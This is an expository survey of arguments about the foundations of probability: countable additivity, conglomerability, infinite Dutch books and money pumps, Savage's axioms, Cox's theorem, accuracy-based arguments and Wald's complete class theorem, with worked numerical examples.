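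Countable additivity can be required by a condition on preferences that doesn't mention infinite sets of bets. Consider the events that the winning number is above 10, above 100, above 1,000 and so on. No number is above all of these limits, so one might expect a bet of $2 on such an event to eventually become less attractive than $1 for certain. De Finetti's agent always prefers the bet, because its credence in each of the events is 1. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) shows that adding a general condition of this kind to its version of Savage's theorem is necessary and sufficient for countable additivity. Someone who finds the lottery credences reasonable will reject the condition, so it mainly clarifies what the disagreement is about.

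### Conglomerability

Violating countable additivity also has strange effects on learning. A partition is a set of mutually exclusive propositions, called cells, one of which must be true. Conglomerability requires an agent's unconditional credence in a proposition to lie within the range of its credences in that proposition given each cell. With finitely many cells, this follows from the laws of probability, because the unconditional credence is a weighted average of the conditional ones.

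Suppose two numbers come from independent lotteries of de Finetti's kind. Given that the first number is 7, the agent is certain that the second is larger, since only seven of the infinitely many tickets are not. The same holds for any other value of the first number, so the agent's credence that the second number is larger is 1 given any value of the first. By symmetry, that credence is 0 given any value of the second. Conglomerability therefore requires an unconditional credence of 1 in the first partition and 0 in the second. No credence can satisfy both requirements, and a credence of 1/2 violates both.

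The cells in this example have a credence of 0, so we can't calculate the conditional credences by division and have to treat them as basic. The mathematician Lester Dubins gave an example that avoids this complication. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they choose a number by a method that gives 1 a chance of 1/2, 2 a chance of 1/4, and so on. If it lands tails, they draw the number from de Finetti's lottery. The agent's credence in "heads and 7" is 1/2 × 1/128 = 1/256, while its credence in "tails and 7" is 0. If the agent learns that the number is 7, it becomes certain that the coin landed heads, and the same is true for any other number.

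The agent therefore starts with a credence of 1/2 in heads and knows it will soon have a credence of 1. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on heads from it for 50 cents, and sell the bet back for $1 once the agent has seen the number. The agent loses 50 cents however the coin lands. The bookmaker's strategy covers infinitely many possible numbers but involves only two trades. So one can't dismiss this loss, as one might dismiss Gabriel's, by pointing out that nobody can make infinitely many bets.

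Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984), in *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, proved how large such failures can be. Every finitely additive probability function is, in exactly one way, a weighted average of a countably additive function and a purely finitely additive one, which has no countably additive part. The weight on the second function is an upper limit on how far an unconditional credence can lie outside the range of the conditional ones. If the union of every infinite sequence of events is an event, no smaller upper limit holds. In the coin example the weight is 1/2, and the credence in heads is 1/2 lower than conglomerability requires. An agent whose credences give the countably additive function a weight of 0.99 can violate conglomerability by at most 0.01, but will still violate it in some partition.

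Arntzenius and colleagues show that Gabriel can even control what he believes by choosing which question to ask. He starts with a credence of 1/2 that God will pick an odd-numbered planet. He can group the planets as {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, with one odd number and two even numbers in each group. If he asks which group contains the chosen planet, his credence in "odd" will fall to 1/3 whatever the answer. Groups of five with one odd number each would lower it to 1/5. Arntzenius and colleagues think rational agents can have credences like Gabriel's, but they count this as a drawback of their view.

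The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom *Trust in Bayes* quotes, denied that non-conglomerability is real. He thought that infinite sets make sense only as limits of finite ones. With two lotteries of 1,000 tickets each, the second number is larger with probability 0.99 if the first is 10, and 0.01 if the first is 990. Averaged over all first numbers, the probability is about 1/2, and nothing odd happens. The trouble starts when we hold the first number fixed and let the second lottery grow without limit, which puts every first number near the bottom of the range. This is a good diagnosis of the example, but it answers de Finetti only if we also accept that nobody may have opinions about an infinite lottery except as a limit of finite ones.

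One could instead require conglomerability and derive countable additivity from it, but this would also rule out many countably additive probabilities. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a square board, which is a countably additive probability. Take a vertical strip that covers a tenth of the board. It contains as many vertical lines as there are points outside it, so we can partition the board into cells that each consist of one line and one outside point. If we learn that the dart landed in a particular cell, we should presumably be nearly certain that it hit the line. So our credence that the dart hit the strip is 1/10, but is close to 1 given any cell. *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* (2016) proves, under some technical assumptions, that countably additive probabilities generally violate conglomerability if they are not also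 additive over larger infinite families.

A defender of countable additivity can refuse to assign credences given events of probability zero. This blocks the dart example but not Dubins's, so it would justify requiring conglomerability only where countable additivity guarantees it. Arntzenius and colleagues object that the defender must then explain what we should believe if we learn which line the dart hit, as we presumably could.

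### Satan's apple

If a sure loss from infinitely many bets is enough to make an agent irrational, an agent with countably additive credences can still be irrational. In a case from Vann McGee, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The first bet wins $3 if tails comes on toss 1 and loses $1 if it never comes. The second loses $4 if tails comes on toss 1 and wins $9 if it comes on toss 2. The third loses $10 on toss 2 and wins $21 on toss 3, and so on. The first three bets are worth $1.50, 25 cents and 12.5 cents on average, and all the later ones are favourable too. But anyone who accepts them all loses exactly $1 whatever happens. If tails comes on toss 2, for example, they win $9 and lose $10.

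McGee's case requires unbounded utilities, so one could respond by requiring rational agents to have bounded utilities. Arntzenius and colleagues have another case that needs neither unbounded utilities nor uncertainty. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from the Garden. Suppose piece n is 1/2ⁿ of the apple, the whole apple has a utility of 1, and staying in the Garden has a utility of 10. Whatever other pieces she takes, taking piece n gets her an extra 1/2ⁿ, because one more piece never makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many. So Eve takes them all and ends up with a utility of 1, when she could have had 10 by taking none.

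If Eve chooses all the pieces at once, she is mistaken to consider them one at a time. With finitely many pieces, there would be a best combination, and it would include every piece that improves every combination it is added to. With infinitely many, there is no best combination, because she can always improve on a finite number by taking one more. She should take a large finite number of pieces, and Gabriel should do the same with Satan's bets. He can consider every bet in an infinite set favourable without being committed to considering the whole set favourable. The infinite counterpart of the Packaging premise therefore fails, and Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that infinite Dutch books do not show anyone's credences to be irrational.

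Eve's problem is worse if she decides about the pieces one at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. She is safe if she can bind herself to stopping after a million pieces. She should also refuse the first piece if she is confident that taking it would lead her to take all the others and that refusing it would lead her to refuse them. But she has to be extremely confident. As James Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues, if she has even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the rest, she will almost certainly take infinitely many. And if she thinks her present choice has no influence on later ones, she should take every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this result. They think Eve is ruined because she cannot bind herself, and that none of her choices is irrational.

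Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that we should reject this defence, because excusing a decision rule whenever it harms only agents who can't bind themselves has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory. The case is also a problem for money-pump arguments. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* observes that agents like Eve can be money-pumped although their preferences have no obvious defect. If so, the fact that someone can be pumped doesn't show that their preferences are irrational.

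Gustafsson replies that agents who satisfy expected utility theory can avoid infinite money pumps by looking ahead. In his example, an exploiter offers an agent more and more money in an infinite series of trades. The agent can stop and keep the money at any point, but if it accepts every trade, it must return everything and pay a fee. Suppose rationality required the agent to accept every trade. At the first step, it would foresee that accepting leads to paying the fee, while refusing costs nothing, so it should refuse, which contradicts the supposition. He uses a more cautious form of backward induction to show that rationality can't even permit accepting every trade.

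He grants that the agent must still forgo a sure benefit, since it could always have had more by stopping a little later. If money-pump arguments treated forgoing a sure benefit as a sign of irrationality, they would wrongly count this agent as irrational, so he rests them on exploitation alone.

However, his proof works only because refusing a trade ends the series, and refusing a piece doesn't end Eve's choices. We can suppose without contradiction that rationality requires her to take every piece. She foresees that she will take all the later pieces whatever she does now, so she will be expelled either way and might as well have the present piece. An exploiter could also make her lose money, rather than merely forgo a benefit, by offering her $1/2ⁿ at each step n and charging $2 if she accepts infinitely many offers. Accepting them all would leave her $1 poorer than refusing them all.

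Gustafsson could set such cases aside and rely on finite pumps, which have a last step to reason back from. That seems reasonable, but anyone who does this can't also use Gabriel's loss to show that credences must be countably additive.

### Dominated acts under Savage's axioms

The problem also arises in Savage's theorem, without any series of bets. His agent must have a credence in every set of states and rank every function from states to outcomes. Wakker shows in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954* (1993) that there must be infinitely many states but they can be countable, although it is often said that there must be at least as many as there are real numbers. Savage's sixth postulate implies that any event with positive credence divides into less probable ones, so each single state has a credence of 0. If the states are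 countable, the credences therefore violate countable additivity, as they do in de Finetti's lottery.

Suppose that in that lottery one act pays nothing and another pays $1/n if ticket n wins. The second act is better in every state. But the first thousand tickets have a total credence of 0, and the act pays less than a tenth of a cent on all the others, so its expected value can't be more than that. Repeating this reasoning with more tickets brings the limit as close to 0 as we like, so the expected value is 0. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two acts, and if they are the only options, the dominated act maximizes expected utility.

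*Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance* (Wakker 1993) gives an example of this kind, in which an agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms is willing to exchange an act for one with a worse outcome in every state. The agent never strictly prefers the worse act, but its willingness to trade is enough for someone to exploit it.

In *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, Shuo Li presents a more general result, proved with Jingni Yang. Suppose there are countably many states and the outcomes form an interval of real numbers, such as amounts of money. Then anyone whose preferences satisfy Savage's axioms is indifferent between some act and another that dominates it, giving a better outcome in every state of some event with positive credence. The proof finds such an event that can be divided into a sequence of events with credence 0, and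 makes the improvements shrink along the sequence, as in the lottery.

Li and Yang assume the axiom of constructibility to guarantee that there is an event of this sort when there are uncountably many states. Roughly, the axiom is that every set can be built up in stages, using only definitions that refer to earlier stages. It is consistent with the usual axioms of set theory if they are consistent, but most set theorists don't believe it. Li and Yang use it to exclude certain very large infinite sets, on which an agent might have a credence in every subset without any event of positive credence dividing into a sequence of events with credence 0. The result for countable states doesn't depend on the axiom.

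*Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) lists several ways to block the construction, including adding dominance as a separate axiom. One can also require countable additivity and give up the assumption that every set of states has a probability. If one act is better than another throughout an event of positive probability, we can divide the event by the size of the gain in utility: above 1, between 1/2 and 1, between 1/3 and 1/2, and so on. Countable additivity implies that at least one of these parts has positive probability, so the better act has the higher expected utility.

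Restricting the acts to those with finitely many possible outcomes is simpler. Improvements then come in only finitely many sizes, and finite additivity is enough to ensure that at least one size has positive probability. Wakker confirms that Savage's axioms respect strict dominance among such acts. Li objects that such restrictions abandon Savage's aim of covering every act. But that aim was already hard to defend because it includes impossible acts, and Gaifman and Liu's version of the theorem leaves out the acts that cause this problem.

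## Arguments for probability without bets: Cox, accuracy and complete classes

Dutch book arguments depend on bets, and Savage's theorem depends on preferences among acts. Other arguments reach much the same conclusions from different starting points. Cox's theorem starts from rules for combining degrees of plausibility, accuracy arguments start from the aim of having credences close to the truth, and the complete class theorem starts from policies that no alternative dominates.

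### Rules for "and" and "not"

Cox never collected his assumptions in one place, so later authors have had to reconstruct them. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, lists five conditions on the plausibility of a proposition given a state of information X:

- Numbers: Each plausibility is a single real number, and everything known to be true has the same, highest number.
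- Logic: Equivalent propositions are equally plausible, logical truths have the highest plausibility, and learning B and C separately has the same effect as learning "B and C". One can also add A to X without contradiction unless X makes not-A certain.
- Negation: The plausibility of not-A depends only on the plausibility of A, and doesn't rise when A becomes more plausible.
- Conjunction: The plausibility of "A and B" is F(x, y), where x is the plausibility of A given B, and y is the plausibility of B. The function F is continuous, and it rises with either number unless the other represents certain falsehood.
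- Universality: The possible plausibilities leave no gaps. For any three of them, some state of information gives the first to a proposition A, the second to B given A, and the third to C given both.

The conjunction condition uses the plausibility of A *given B* because the separate plausibilities of two propositions can't determine the plausibility of their conjunction. On a single toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" are equally plausible, but "heads and heads" is possible while "heads and tails" is not. Van Horn admits he has no compelling argument against letting F depend on further numbers as well, though the simpler rule has caused little controversy.

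"A and B and C" is the same proposition however we group it. Let x be the plausibility of A given B and C, y that of B given C, and z that of C. Then

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

so F is associative. This excludes many otherwise reasonable rules. For instance, suppose plausibilities run from 0 to 1 and F averages the product of two numbers with the smaller of the two. If x and y are 1/2 and z is 1/4, one grouping gives "A and B and C" a plausibility of 11/64 and the other gives it 9/64.

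János Aczél proved that if F is associative, continuous and increasing, we can rescale plausibilities so that F becomes multiplication. To see why, we can pick a plausibility t between the two extremes and count how many copies of t combine to give any other plausibility. Combining m copies with n copies gives m + n copies because F is associative, and continuity lets us count fractions of a copy. Since the counts add, F becomes multiplication if we replace each plausibility with (1/2)ⁿ, where n is its count.

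Suppose an agent assigns 1 to a certainty, 1/2 to a fair coin landing heads once, 1/3 to two heads in a row, 1/4 to three, and so on. These numbers are not probabilities, since two heads in a row should get 1/4. But replacing every 1/(n + 1) with 1/2ⁿ turns them into probabilities and keeps the propositions in the same order of plausibility.

Multiplication still works if we raise all the numbers to the same power, so we can choose the power that gives 1/2 to any proposition that is exactly as plausible as its negation. Now let S(x) be the plausibility of the negation of a proposition with plausibility x. Suppose B has plausibility y and "A and B" has plausibility x. There are two ways to calculate the plausibility of "B and not-A":

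- Start with B, which has plausibility y. Given B, the plausibility of A is x/y, so that of not-A is S(x/y). The result is y × S(x/y).
- Start with "not both A and B", which has plausibility S(x). Since not-B implies it, the plausibility of not-B given it is S(y)/S(x), and that of B is S(S(y)/S(x)). The result is S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

The two results must be equal. Together with the other conditions, this allows only S(x) = 1 − x. For example, if "rain" has a plausibility of 0.6 and "wind and rain" has a plausibility of 0.2, both methods give "rain without wind" a plausibility of 0.4. Additivity for any finite number of propositions then follows from the rules for "and" and "not".

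Much of the strength of Cox's theorem comes from requiring plausibility to be a single number, which makes any two propositions comparable. Glenn Shafer objected that one number can't represent ignorance. Someone with no idea whether there is life around Sirius might consider "life" and "no life" equally plausible, which gives life a probability of 1/2. If they list "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets" instead, equal plausibilities give life a probability of 1/3. Van Horn replies that the lists express different information, because someone who uses the longer one is aware that life needs planets. This removes the contradiction but doesn't show that an ignorant person must have a number at all. For that, he relies mainly on the argument that a one-number theory is simpler.

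The requirement that F be strictly increasing also matters. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described a system in which "A and B" is as plausible as the less plausible of its two parts, so F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. This rule is associative and continuous, but no rescaling turns it into multiplication.

### Twelve possibilities that break the theorem

Universality looks like a technicality, but without it the theorem is false. Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, constructed an agent that meets the other conditions but whose plausibilities can't be rescaled into probabilities. It considers twelve possibilities in four groups of three, and its plausibilities are very nearly proportional to weights:

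| Group | Weights | What F must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 |

Halpern also multiplies the weights in each later group by a large power of ten, which doesn't affect comparisons within a group. In group 1, the first possibility has plausibility 3/5 given the first two, the first two have 5/11 given the whole group, and the first has 3/11 given the whole group. Group 4 contains the anomaly. The agent weights its first two possibilities 3 and 2 given only those two, but 3 − δ and 2 + δ given the whole group, where δ is a tiny positive number.

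If F were associative, combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 would give the same value whichever adjacent pair we combined first. Starting with the first pair gives 3/19, by groups 1 and 3, but starting with the last pair gives (3 − δ)/19, by groups 2 and 4, so F is not associative. The argument for associativity doesn't apply to this agent, because none of its propositions have those three plausibilities in sequence.

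Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof of Cox's theorem in 1994 by assuming that such sequences come arbitrarily close to every possible triple of numbers. But this requires infinitely many possibilities, so his version can't cover an agent that is only thinking about a pair of dice. Halpern describes several repairs in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*. One is to add an endless series of coin tosses to the agent's possibilities, as Savage did for a different purpose. Another is to require the same F and S in every finite problem, so that triples missing from one problem appear in another. A third is to assume that the associativity of F and the equation for S hold for all numbers. Paul Snow pointed out that Cox had explicitly assumed in 1946 that F is associative. Halpern doubts that this assumption helps, because it constrains how the agent would combine plausibilities it never has.

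Van Horn's universality condition resembles the second repair. He thinks a system of reasoning that worked in only one problem would be of little value, just as mathematicians would make little progress if every new subject needed its own logic. He also argues that even one finite problem can involve infinitely many plausibilities. Suppose all we know about a point is that it lies somewhere on the edge of a right-angled triangle. The plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly with the triangle's stated height, even though the question stays the same.

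This is a good defence of universality for a general method of reasoning, but a weaker one for a particular agent with a fixed, finite set of opinions, who may never need the missing plausibilities. A bookmaker could still exploit Halpern's agent with conditional bets, but Cox's theorem was supposed to make the appeal to bets unnecessary.

Alexander Terenin and David Draper proposed another repair in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015). They replaced the density assumption with a requirement that the agent reason consistently about repetitions of the same event, which would have made the theorem apply to dice. They later withdrew the paper because of a critical error that they couldn't repair within its framework. Simpler statements of the theorem remain in use. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) presents it as following from real-valued beliefs,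 agreement with classical logic in the limit of certainty, and consistency between different lines of reasoning. Those three conditions are not enough, since Dubois and Prade's system meets them.

### Credences that are closer to the truth

Accuracy arguments are based on the idea that an agent should minimize the distance between its credences and the truth. The best-known measure of this distance is the Brier score, where lower is better. For each proposition, we take the difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) and square it, then add up the squares.

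Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A. Its squared-error score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether A is true or false. Credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 either way. The agent can therefore tell, without knowing whether A is true, that another pair of credences is closer to the truth.

The accuracy argument uses the same geometry as de Finetti's proof of the Dutch book theorem. The Brier score is the squared distance between the list of credences and the list of truth values. For any incoherent list of credences, the nearest coherent list is closer to the truth values in every possible case. De Finetti's proof uses the gap between these two lists of credences to set the bookmaker's stakes, while the accuracy argument treats it as a measure of needless inaccuracy.

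Predd and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove this for a large class of scores. Their theorem covers finitely many propositions. It assumes that the total score is the sum of the scores for the separate propositions, that each score changes continuously with the credence, and that the score is strictly proper, meaning that every agent with coherent credences expects its own credences to score better than any others. Under these assumptions, for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible case, and no set of credences even weakly dominates a coherent one. Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss have since proved the result without assuming that the total is a sum. For infinite sets of forecasts, *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) defines one kind of coherence by comparing only finitely many scores at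 a time, much as de Finetti considered only finite sets of bets.

We can check that the Brier score is strictly proper with a line of algebra. If an agent's credence in A is p, the score it expects from a credence of q is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p. The absolute-value score, which adds up the differences without squaring them, does not have this property. By that score, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in A expects a score of 0.48 from its own credence, but only 0.40 from a credence of 1.

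The theorem fails for the absolute-value score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example with three propositions, exactly one of which is true. Credences of 1/3 in each always score 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while credences of 0 always score 1. The incoherent credences therefore dominate the coherent ones, so the argument for probabilism needs a reason to reject this measure.

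### Who chooses the scoring rule?

James Joyce's original accuracy argument, published in 1998, assumed that if two sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is *less* inaccurate than either. He reasoned that if moving some distance in a given direction doesn't improve accuracy, moving the same distance again shouldn't improve it either. Patrick Maher replied that this reasoning shows only that the halfway set is no *more* inaccurate. The absolute-value score meets this weaker condition, and Maher proved that the condition can't support the argument.

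In 2009 Joyce instead required that no credences dominate coherent ones. He argued that any coherent credences could match the objective chances, and that an agent that knew those chances would be right to adopt them as its credences. No acceptable measure of accuracy should therefore rate other credences as better in every case. Alan Hájek objected that coherent credences about the chances themselves may not be possible chances, since it isn't obvious that such claims have chances. The Encyclopedia suggests that the same may be true of claims about ethics or mathematics, and adds that a parallel argument would protect incoherent credences too. Suppose a mischievous god tells an agent that some incoherent credences are the only rational response to its evidence. If the agent should then adopt them, no acceptable measure could rate any other credences as better in every case. The natural reply,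 that incoherent credences can never be the rational response, assumes what the accuracy argument was meant to establish.

Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew derived the Brier score from a set of conditions, including that inaccuracy must increase with straight-line distance from the truth. The Encyclopedia objects that they give no reason to prefer this measure to the distance walked along a grid of streets, which leads to the absolute-value score.

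A more recent proposal by Robert Williams and Pettigrew avoids assuming a measure of distance. It requires that, if an agent has the same credence in every proposition in a set, the most accurate credence is the proportion of those propositions that are true. If two of three are true, that is 2/3. The Brier score meets this requirement, but under the absolute-value score a credence of 1 is the most accurate. Among scores that add up across propositions and change continuously, exactly the strictly proper ones meet the requirement. The requirement is attractive, but it assumes part of the conclusion. Exactly one of A and not-A is true, so it immediately implies that credences of (0.5, 0.5) are more accurate than (0.6, 0.6) whatever happens.

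Another approach derives the score from the agent's decisions. If credences matter because we act on them, we can score a credence by how much worse the agent does by acting on it than it would have done by knowing the truth. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates the general result, known since Savage's work in 1971, that a scoring rule is proper exactly when some decision problem generates it in this way. (A proper score, unlike a strictly proper one, allows other credences to tie with the agent's own.) The umbrella decision alone doesn't generate a strictly proper score, because credences of 0.7 and 0.9 in rain lead the first walker to the same act.

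Averaging over many decisions gives a finer measure. Suppose someone will offer the agent a £1 ticket on A at a price equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £1, and the agent buys whenever the price is below its credence q. If A is true, the agent misses profitable tickets at prices above q, for an average loss of (1 − q)²/2. If A is false, it buys worthless tickets at prices below q, for an average loss of q²/2. These losses are half the Brier score. An agent that expects other decisions will have a different score, but that score will be strictly proper as long as any two different credences would lead to different choices in some of those decisions.

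Scoring credences by decisions makes strict propriety much less arbitrary, but it also brings back the betting prices that accuracy arguments were supposed to avoid. Hedden would deny that an agent with incoherent credences has to buy bets at every price below its credence. Someone who values accuracy for its own sake avoids this problem but needs another defence of strict propriety, and none of the existing ones is very persuasive to a person who doesn't already accept probabilism.

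A different worry is that accuracy can conflict with evidence. Suppose the agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A knows that the chance of A is 0.6. By the Brier score, every coherent pair that dominates these credences gives A a credence between about 0.49 and 0.51. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson object that an agent who switched to one of these pairs would ignore the known chance. The best reply is that dominance only counts against the original pair, so the agent can switch to 0.6 in A and 0.4 in not-A instead. Nothing dominates these credences, even though they score worse than the original pair if A is false.

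The method also gives surprising results for outright beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes scores that reward each true belief and penalize each false one. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point and a false belief loses 2. In a ten-ticket lottery with one winner, believing of every ticket that it will lose earns 9 − 2 = 7 points, while suspending judgment earns 0. Ten beliefs that can't all be true are therefore guaranteed to score higher than having no opinion.

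### Accuracy and learning

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argue that conditionalization is the updating plan that an agent with coherent credences should expect to be most accurate. They assume that the agent will receive exactly one of several propositions as evidence. A plan's expected score is then a weighted average of its expected scores given each possible piece of evidence, calculated using the agent's credences conditional on that evidence. Because the scoring rule is strictly proper, those conditional credences have the best expected score in each case, so the best plan is to adopt them.

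The agent in Lewis's Dutch book has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.6 in H given E, but will move to 0.5 in H on learning E. Conditional on E, it expects a Brier score of 0.25 from a later credence of 0.5 in H, and 0.24 from one of 0.6. So its plan is slightly worse than conditionalizing by its own present credences. Peter Brown had made a similar argument about utility in 1976, showing that conditionalizing has the best expected results for any later decision.

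Both arguments assume that the agent should maximize an expected value, which some decision theorists reject. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, therefore replace expected accuracy with dominance. They score an agent's initial credences and its updating plan together, by adding the inaccuracy of the initial credences to the inaccuracy of the credences it will have after learning the evidence. If the agent doesn't plan to update its initial credences by conditionalization, some coherent credences paired with a plan to conditionalize them have a lower total inaccuracy in every possible case. No alternative dominates a pair that is coherent and conditionalizes.

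Lewis's agent is again an example. We can score its initial credences in the three cases below and, if E is true, its later credence in H:

| | Lewis's agent | A dominating alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Initial credence in "E and H" | 0.3 | 0.275 |
| Initial credence in "E and not-H" | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| Initial credence in "not-E" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Later credence in H on learning E | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Total score if E and H are true | 1.03 | 1.02875 |
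| Total score if E is true and H false | 1.23 | 1.22875 |
| Total score if E is false | 0.38 | 0.37625 |

The alternative is to start with a credence of 0.55 in H given E and plan to keep it. This compromise between the agent's initial 0.6 and planned 0.5 is more accurate overall whatever happens.

The theorem counts against the mismatch between credences and plan, but leaves open which of them the agent should change. It also doesn't show that an agent who planned to conditionalize must do so when the time comes. Pettigrew and Briggs compare an agent who abandons the plan to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning, changes their mind, and sells them for slightly less in the afternoon. Never buying the tickets would have been better whatever happened, but changing one's mind isn't irrational. A sceptic can also deny that an agent should care about its total accuracy over time, and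 Pettigrew and Briggs admit they don't know how to settle this.

In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), Pettigrew returns to an earlier argument that applies after the evidence has arrived. The agent evaluates its options with its old credences, but counts only the cases that the evidence leaves open. On learning E, Lewis's agent would weight H by 0.3 and not-H by 0.2, and the credence in H with the best weighted score is 0.6. The argument gives the agent a reason to conditionalize at that moment without appealing to a plan. However, conditionalization consists mostly of dropping the excluded cases and keeping the old weights on the rest, so a sceptic is unlikely to grant the premise.

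### Policies that nothing dominates

The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, is about policies, which are rules for choosing an act based on the evidence. Each act has a loss in each state, a number for how bad the act would be there. A policy's risk function gives its average loss in each state, over everything the agent might observe there. A policy is admissible if no available policy dominates it, and it is Bayes for a prior (an assignment of probabilities to the states) if no policy has a lower average risk when the states are weighted by the prior.

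In the earlier example of the first walker with the umbrella, we can define the loss as the best utility available in that day's weather minus the utility the walker gets. Mornings are cloudy on 80 per cent of rainy days and 30 per cent of dry ones.

| Policy | Risk if it rains | Risk if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 0 | 5 |
| Take it only on cloudy mornings | 1 | 1.5 |
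| Take it only on clear mornings | 4 | 3.5 |
| Never take it | 5 | 0 |

We can plot each policy as a point, with its risk in rain on the horizontal axis and its risk in dry weather on the vertical one. By randomizing between policies, the walker can reach any point on a line between two of them, so the available points fill a region with no dents. If a policy is admissible, no available point lies below and to the left of it. We can therefore draw a straight line through the policy's point that keeps the whole region on or above it. The line can't slope upwards, so it has an equation of the form

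w₁ × (risk in rain) + w₂ × (risk in dry weather) = constant

where neither weight is negative. Dividing the weights by their sum makes them a prior. Since every available point is on or above the line, no policy has a lower average risk by that prior, so the admissible policy is Bayes. With more than two states, the same argument uses a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

Taking the umbrella only on cloudy mornings, for example, is a Bayes policy for any prior probability of rain from 3/11 to 7/9. If the prior is 0.6, conditionalizing raises the probability of rain to 0.8 on a cloudy morning and lowers it to 0.3 on a clear one. The walker should take the umbrella when rain is more likely than not, so she takes it only on cloudy mornings.

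The converse, that no policy dominates a Bayes policy, needs a prior that gives every state a positive probability. A dominating policy would have lower risk in some state and no higher risk in any, so its prior-weighted average risk would be lower, which is impossible because a Bayes policy minimizes that average. The argument fails if the prior gives some state zero probability, because risk in that state doesn't affect the average. Similarly, someone who is certain it won't rain will accept a bet that loses money if it rains and pays nothing otherwise.

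The theorem is most informative about policies that cover several decisions. Suppose the walker always takes the umbrella, which minimizes expected loss only if the prior probability of rain is at least 7/9. The walker also accepts a bet that loses 0.6 units of utility if it rains and gains 0.4 if it doesn't, which is worthwhile only if that probability is at most 0.4. Each choice is admissible by itself, but together they have risks of 0.6 in rain and 4.6 in dry weather. The walker could instead refuse the bet and choose at random between always taking the umbrella and taking it only on cloudy mornings, picking the first rule with probability 0.4. The combined policy is therefore inadmissible, because this alternative has the same risk in rain and a risk of only 2.9 in dry weather.

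### Infinite problems and infinitesimal priors

With infinitely many states, an admissible policy may not be Bayes for any ordinary prior. A standard example is estimating an unknown quantity from one measurement with a normally distributed error, where the loss is the squared error of the estimate. Reporting the measurement is admissible. But if the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero whose standard deviation is ten times that of the error, the best estimate is about 0.99 times the measurement. If the standard deviation is a hundred times that of the error, the best estimate is about 0.9999 times the measurement. The factor gets closer to 1 as the prior widens but never reaches it, so reporting the measurement is not the best estimate under any of these priors.

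Statisticians often handle such cases with a sequence of ever wider priors, or with an "improper" prior whose total is infinite. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, instead let the prior give states infinitesimal probabilities. They prove that a policy is admissible if and only if it is Bayes, among the ordinary policies, for some such prior that gives every ordinary state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability. This restores the match between admissible policies and positive priors. It also implies that Blyth's method, which proves admissibility using a sequence of ordinary priors, can in principle succeed for every admissible policy.

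An earlier paper by Duanmu and Roy, *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016), extends the straight-line argument to an infinite set of states. They enclose that set in a larger one that behaves mathematically like a finite set, then separate the available risks from the better ones much as in the two-state diagram. However, the resulting prior may not resemble any probabilities a person could state or check.

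### What a prior says about the agent

Even in finite problems, the prior need not be anyone's belief. Suppose a walker has no opinion about rain and wants to minimize the risk in whichever weather is worse for the policy. The walker should then take an umbrella with probability 10/11 on cloudy mornings and never on other mornings, which gives a risk of 15/11 in either weather. This policy is Bayes for a prior probability of rain of 3/11. But the 3/11 comes entirely from the losses and the reliability of the clouds as a sign of rain, so the walker would follow the same policy in a desert or a rainforest.

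A defender can reply that an agent that acts as if it had a prior has all the coherence that matters in practice. That is reasonable if the aim is to evaluate policies, but it gives up the claim that a rational agent must have probabilistic credences. Admissibility alone is also a weak standard for policies. Always taking the umbrella, regardless of the clouds, is admissible because it is the Bayes policy for someone almost certain of rain.

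The complete class theorem also assumes that the agent evaluates known chances by their expected loss. To calculate a risk, we average losses over what the agent might observe, and to fill in the region between policies, we average them over the results of randomizing. Someone who rejects independence can reject these averages, and someone with preferential gaps may have no single loss for each outcome. The theorem can therefore extend expected utility from known chances to unknown ones, but only for agents that already maximize it when the chances are known.

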